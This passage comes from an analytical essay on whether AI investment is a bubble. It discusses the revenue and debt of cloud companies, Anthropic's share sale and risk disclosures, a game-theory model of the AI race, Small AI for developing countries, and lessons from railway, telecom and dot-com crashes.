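The costs are a bigger problem. A 10% return on $3 trillion is $300 billion a year, so revenue of $390 billion leaves only $90 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. Suppose half of the $3 trillion buys chips that last six years. Replacing them would cost $250 billion a year, raising the revenue needed to at least $550 billion, not counting electricity or staff. That figure depends heavily on how long the chips last, which is already disputed. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 crash, accused cloud companies of assuming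 too long a life for their chips and servers. He thought this could inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

In his June 2026 essay, Chakravorti cites Bain's estimate that AI will need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030, three times JP Morgan's figure, and will fall $800 billion short. The estimates are too far apart to predict the size of the 2030 gap with any confidence, but present revenue is well below both revenue targets.

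He adds two reasons why the gap may be hard to close. One is that companies' debts last longer than their sales contracts. Oracle has disclosed $248 billion of data-centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years, but its customers' contracts often run for five, so it must renew them or find new customers for another decade or more. The other is that freely available models are pushing down the price of using AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year. If prices fall 40% in a year, a company has to sell two-thirds more to keep its revenue level, and more than three times as much to double it.

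His investment advice in the same essay fits poorly with the warning. He argues that lasting profits go to whoever owns the layer that everyone else must pay for, and gives Cisco's routers in 1999 as an example. But data centres are also infrastructure that others pay to use. And MacCarthy notes that the Dow Jones index of shares in Cisco's industry, communications technology, fell 86% in the crash that followed.

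### From cash to debt

In October 2025, analysts who denied there was a bubble had a good answer to worries about the spending. Fortune (2025) summarised their argument that technology companies were paying for the build-out with their own cash instead of risky debt, that share valuations were below those of 2000, and that even a crash would not push the United States into recession. One of the most bullish, Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush, expected the big cloud companies to spend $3 trillion over three years, about the same sum that worried Chakravorti.

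The argument about cash has since become much weaker. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The $3 trillion in the title is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by five companies, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

The Bank of England also warned in December 2025 that US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, which raised the risk of "a sharp correction" (Fortune, 2025). By November 2026 it was more worried about borrowing. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex,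 circular and opaque" and still thought share prices were stretched on some measures, even after they had fallen that autumn.

Investors kept buying despite his warning. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and the shares closed their first day 17% higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). In June Chakravorti had expected the company to seek $60 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reported that the share price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above that price by 4 December.

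The sale is weak evidence that the shares are worth the price, since one would expect eager buyers in either a boom or a bubble. It does make Anthropic less likely to fail suddenly, because it now has a lot more cash. But AllMind puts the company's announced commitments to buy computing power at more than $180 billion, over twice what it raised.

### Bubble or boom?

Sharma makes the most developed case for a bubble. He looks for four signs, which he calls the "Four O's", and finds all of them in AI: the assets are overvalued and over-owned, and the industry has too much investment and too much debt. He accepts that the technology is real and that AI companies' revenue is three times what earlier digital industries had at the same stage. He thinks these strengths make a bubble more likely, because the most important inventions attract the most reckless investment.

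Chakravorti worries that some of the profits are circular. A large technology company invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the investor's cloud services, and the investor books the payment as revenue. Huxiu's version of the essay also estimates about $3 trillion more over the next decade in hidden debt, such as leases that companies keep off their balance sheets.

Sharma also argues that US government deficits of over 6% of GDP support more than half of corporate profits. When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference becomes income for others, including companies. His estimate comes from an accounting identity, which balances by definition, so it can't show that profits would halve if the deficit disappeared. But it supports his choice of trigger. He expects bond investors, alarmed by government debt, to demand higher interest rates, which would make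 it hard for AI companies that depend on borrowing to keep expanding.

Other pessimists relied on the premise that AI models would not get much better, which has proved wrong. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argued that adding more data and computing power would not lead to general intelligence and that the data-centre bubble "will pop". MacCarthy wrote in November 2025 that the underlying models were "probably about as good as they are going to get", but METR's measurements show that public models could handle far longer tasks a year later. Chakravorti's warning doesn't depend on this premise, because a model can keep improving and still lose money if it costs more to build and run than customers will pay.

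As of November 2025, the analyst Azeem Azhar disagreed that AI was a bubble. He defines a boom as a period of investment that earnings eventually catch up with. He uses five gauges to tell a boom from a bubble: strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, share valuations and the quality of funding. He treats zero or one gauge in the red as a boom, two as a reason for caution, and three or more as a bubble.

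Nolan reports that only the industry strain gauge was red, because AI revenue covered about a sixth of the industry's investment. That comparison is harsh, since a data centre built this year should earn money for several years. But all the other gauges were getting worse. Funding was already one of the weaker ones, and borrowing in 2026 has presumably not improved it.

Andy Wu of Harvard Business School thinks it is more useful to ask who would lose. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, he says the largest companies could earn less from cloud computing than they hoped but would not be in financial distress, because they have plenty of customers without AI. He sees the real danger for companies that build models and for "neoclouds", which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Both depend on AI growing at a particular speed. OpenAI has promised contracts of $100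 billion to several suppliers, and some of those suppliers have borrowed money based on those contracts. If OpenAI grows quickly but not quickly enough, those suppliers could owe more than they can repay.

The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit* goes further and describes the risk as an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad AI one.

Wu's distinction usefully corrects talk of a single crash, and it still looks right about the model builders. It fits Meta and Alphabet less well now that their spending exceeds the cash they generate. Both companies could survive heavy losses, but those losses would affect their shareholders and everyone who owns an S&P 500 fund.

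### The "Public Risk Statement"

Chakravorti returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he praised the company's prospectus, the document that tells investors what they are buying, as unusually candid about risk. Meta's had 15,600 words on risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But he objected that Anthropic's prospectus covers only what AI could cost its shareholders and ignores the harm its products could do to everyone else.

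Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. He says its reports so far describe effort instead of results. As a model, he offers his Register of AI Risks & Remedies, a collaboration with the charity Oxfam. It lists 103 risks, who bore the consequences, and whether a remedy exists.

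Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once but never mentions the loss of human skills. Under his proposal, Anthropic would disclose who checks its AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. If customers are saving money by skipping those checks, the savings may not last, and Anthropic could lose the sales that depend on them. Shareholders have good reason to want this information, especially since Workday found that checking and correcting AI's work takes up over a third of the time AI saves.

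His examples of harm suit the purpose less well. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Amnesty International documented the Dutch case in 2021, before Anthropic sold any product, and the Kenyan work was for OpenAI. Both belong in a general register of AI harms, but Anthropic could not report either as its own.

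## His argument that a crash could do some good

In his December 2025 article, Chakravorti asked whether there could be a "good bust". As IBGC summarises it, he thought a crash could be really bad or "not such a bad thing after all". The hopeful case rests on his treadmill argument, that no AI company can safely slow down while its rivals speed up. A crash would slow them all at once, and their money and engineers could then go to better uses.

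In *How GPT Mania Could Harm AI Innovation* (2023), Chakravorti had already warned that the race to build GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT, could "divert essential resources" from AI with more social value.

Others made similar arguments when technology shares fell sharply in November 2026. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, wrote that the sell-off could give the industry badly needed discipline, and that AI can thrive even if many of the companies paying for it falter. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expected slower construction to let developers concentrate on useful applications. Digital Planet also lists an article on the possible benefits of a crash, including cheaper AI, less strain on power supplies and more time for governments to deal with AI's risks. The listing names no author,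 so the article may not be Chakravorti's.

### Why nobody stops first

A simple game shows how a race can trap the companies in it. The game and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Chakravorti. Two companies each choose whether to hold back or to race for more powerful models, and they earn these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 (rival gets 3) | 0 (rival gets 4) |
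| **Company races** | 4 (rival gets 0) | 1 (rival gets 1) |

If its rival holds back, a company earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose a crash makes capital more expensive and lowers the payoff for racing by 2. If its rival holds back, a company gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it loses 1 by racing and gets 0 by holding back. Both companies therefore hold back and get 3 each, which is more than they got by racing before the crash.

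But the shock ends the race in this game only if it cuts both companies' payoffs from racing by more than 1. If it cuts them by only 0.5, both companies keep racing and earn less. If only one company depends on borrowed money, that company drops out and its cash-rich rival races on alone for a payoff of 4. This is a realistic worry, because Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses and OpenAI does not. A crash might leave fewer companies racing without ending the race.

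Goswami (2026), an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, uses almost the same game in *The AI Investment Cycle* to explain why companies overinvest even when they suspect they are doing so. Goswami adds that real companies' choices affect each other's options. When one company gets ahead, the others find it harder to hire engineers and buy chips, so catching up costs more and holding back alone becomes even riskier.

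Even if the race stopped, the money might not be put to better use. Talent might be easier to redirect. According to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the dot-com crash left many skilled developers looking for work at salaries that start-ups could afford, and made investors choosier. But companies also pay for much of the research that uses AI in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting, as Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They could cut this research quickly after a crash, because it costs a lot and rarely brings an immediate profit. Some of the socially useful work that Chakravorti wants to protect might therefore be among the first to be cut.

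### Small AI

The use he most wants to see is Small AI, his term for AI that aims for "good enough" power and a clear purpose. In his October 2025 article, Chakravorti argued that the best opportunities are in developing countries, where 6.7 billion people live. He listed farming, health care, education, climate forecasting and financial services, and put the market at $200 billion or more. He also said people there trust AI more, which would remove one of the obstacles he sees in American companies.

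His estimate comes to about $30 per person. Even if the total is a yearly figure, it is only about half of the $390 billion a year that Big AI would have to bring in on nearly $3 trillion of spending. Small AI could be a good business for the companies that build it, but it would not rescue Big AI's investors.

The World Bank uses the term in much the same way, for practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) shows the need for them, reporting that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that low-income countries account for under 1% of ChatGPT use.

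Some of these tools are already in use. United Nations University describes Nuru, an app that lets Kenyan farmers photograph a diseased leaf and get an immediate diagnosis without a continuous internet connection. Other African farmers receive very local weather forecasts by text message. In health care, simple tools can read rapid tests with a basic smartphone's camera.

In eTrade for all's *How the World Bank Group is scaling practical AI for development*, the Bank says that lightweight AI tutors have helped students learn as much as they would in an extra year of school. It also reports that handheld devices help to screen people for tuberculosis where broadband is unreliable.

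These results are promising, but the Bank is promoting the approach. In its farming and health examples, it describes what the tools can do, not how much harvests or health improved. A correct diagnosis does little for a farmer who can't afford the treatment. Digital Planet has a project on the economic outcomes of African smallholders, which are the right thing to measure.

Big and Small AI also overlap more than his contrast suggests. An app that recognises leaf diseases doesn't need a large language model, but a tutor or health adviser that can hold a conversation in a local language will often start from one. Goswami recommends that India adapt freely available general models to Indian languages, health documents and farm data, because this costs far less than training its own. He says the free models match the best commercial ones after about six months. Speakers at a conference session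 on small AI agreed that it complements large models rather than competing with them, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change*.

Part of Small AI is therefore a by-product of the race that Chakravorti criticises. The boom has also made it cheaper. Goswami reports that AI use that cost $60 in 2021 now costs about six cents, so AI did not need a crash to become affordable. Goswami notes that the existing free models would stay available whichever companies failed, but after a crash there might be fewer new ones to adapt. The boom competes with Small AI for engineers but also supplies it with models, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

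### What earlier bubbles left behind

A crash also looks less wasteful if the boom leaves something useful behind, as Britain's railway boom of the 1840s did. Goswami writes that planned investment in railways reached about 7% of GDP at the boom's peak. Investors had expected dividends of 10% and got about 2%, but by 1850 the country had 6,000 miles of railway. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told Transformer that hardly any of the lines fell out of use, because they earned enough to cover their running costs.

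American telecoms companies did something similar in the 1990s, when they laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre. Odlyzko says they assumed that internet traffic was growing tenfold every year, when it was only doubling. At the peak of the boom, 85–95% of the fibre carried no traffic. Several of the companies went bankrupt, but the next generation of internet businesses got cheap bandwidth from their cables.

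Frey doubts that AI will leave a similar legacy. In *The AI bubble's shaky math* (Arab News, November 2025), he writes that AI "is not laying track; it is running a treadmill". Unlike Chakravorti, he uses the treadmill to describe the need to keep buying new chips. Fibre stays in the ground while companies upgrade the electronics at each end, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School adds, in Transformer, that companies may expect only three to five years of use from an AI data centre. Its chips are poorly suited to ordinary computing, and it is often far from potential users, where land and power are cheap.

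Goswami replies that AI is a "productive bubble", in which investors may lose their money but society keeps what they paid for. New tenants can move into a data centre, and new companies can buy equipment cheaply from bankrupt ones. He relies on the work of Carlota Perez, an economist who argues that bubbles finance the networks on which later growth depends. But Perez does not think AI data centres fit her theory. She told Transformer that railways and similar networks opened up new markets, whereas AI data centres are production capacity, like "very expensive steel plants".

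A steel plant can still be useful to whoever buys it cheaply, so the bigger problem for Goswami's argument is time. By his account, demand took about a decade to catch up with the surplus fibre, and most of today's AI chips would be obsolete by then. They would be useful after a crash only if new users took them over within a few years. That is possible, because Goswami also finds that demand for running AI models, as opposed to training them, already exceeds the available capacity.

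To speed this up, Ramzanali suggests that Congress let federal research laboratories buy data centres from bankrupt companies and turn them into a public cloud. Researchers would then have computing power without depending on the largest technology companies. But if Congress acted slowly, the chips could be outdated by the time the laboratories bought them.

Buildings, grid connections and power lines last much longer than chips. But Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, points out that someone must still pay for transmission lines if the data centres meant to use them never need the power. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, is less worried and thinks policymakers generally know how to keep such costs off other customers' electricity bills.

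The longest-lasting legacy may be the AI models that companies have already released and the knowledge of how to build such models. These don't wear out, and Small AI can use them.

### What a crash would cost

Economists can say more about the harm, because bubbles have burst before. Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, makes this point in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) and looks to past recessions for what might follow an AI crash. He gives the dot-com and housing bubbles as examples of sudden reckonings.

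Ramzanali's figures show how different the two crashes were. After the dot-com crash, Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, the US entered a recession in March 2001 and the Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its peak. After the housing crash, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs, 10 million lost their homes and household wealth fell by 26%. He thinks an AI crash could resemble either one, and that American households could lose more than $20 trillion if share prices fell as far as they did after 2000.

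How much harm a crash did would depend largely on debt. Frey argues that the dot-com crash did limited damage because most of the losses fell on shareholders. When companies borrow, their losses can spread to banks and insurers, and then to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Odlyzko says the British railway crash of the 1840s did not harm the economy too badly, because investors bore the losses and the major banks were untouched. American railways relied more on bonds. In 1873 the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway could not sell the railway's bonds and suspended payments, which set off a depression that lasted for years.

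AI companies have borrowed much more since Chakravorti wrote about a good bust, so a crash now would probably do more damage than one in December 2025. This is a serious problem for his argument. A small fall in share prices might not stop the race, and a fall large enough to stop it could cause a recession, which could also cut the aid and investment that Small AI projects need. Both companies in the two-company game are better off after the crash, but the game leaves out the builders who lose their jobs and the pensioners who lose their savings.

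Another risk is that the gains would go to China. Chatham House, a London research institute, expects in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) that American AI companies in financial trouble would raise their prices and seek more military contracts. That is nearly the opposite of the shift to useful, affordable AI that Chakravorti hopes for. Chinese companies, which already favour smaller and cheaper models, could then take over much of the developing world's market.

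A Kenyan farmer might be happy with a cheap Chinese model, so in one sense this outcome would give Chakravorti what he wants. Chatham House worries more about the risks that come with it, including espionage, hidden backdoors and a dependence that becomes harder to escape as countries build more services on Chinese systems. Chatham House wrongly assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, but the scenario does not depend on that assumption.

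China has since had a crash. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, reports that its AI-tech share index fell by 40% even as Chinese models gained world market share. This is the best recent evidence that AI can keep spreading while its investors lose money. But the companies in that index were worth only $1.2 trillion before the fall, compared with well over $25 trillion for all AI-related companies. Baker, an American economist who also sees opportunities in a crash, expects one in the United States to hurt the economy badly in the short term, as data-centre construction nearly stops and shareholders spend less.
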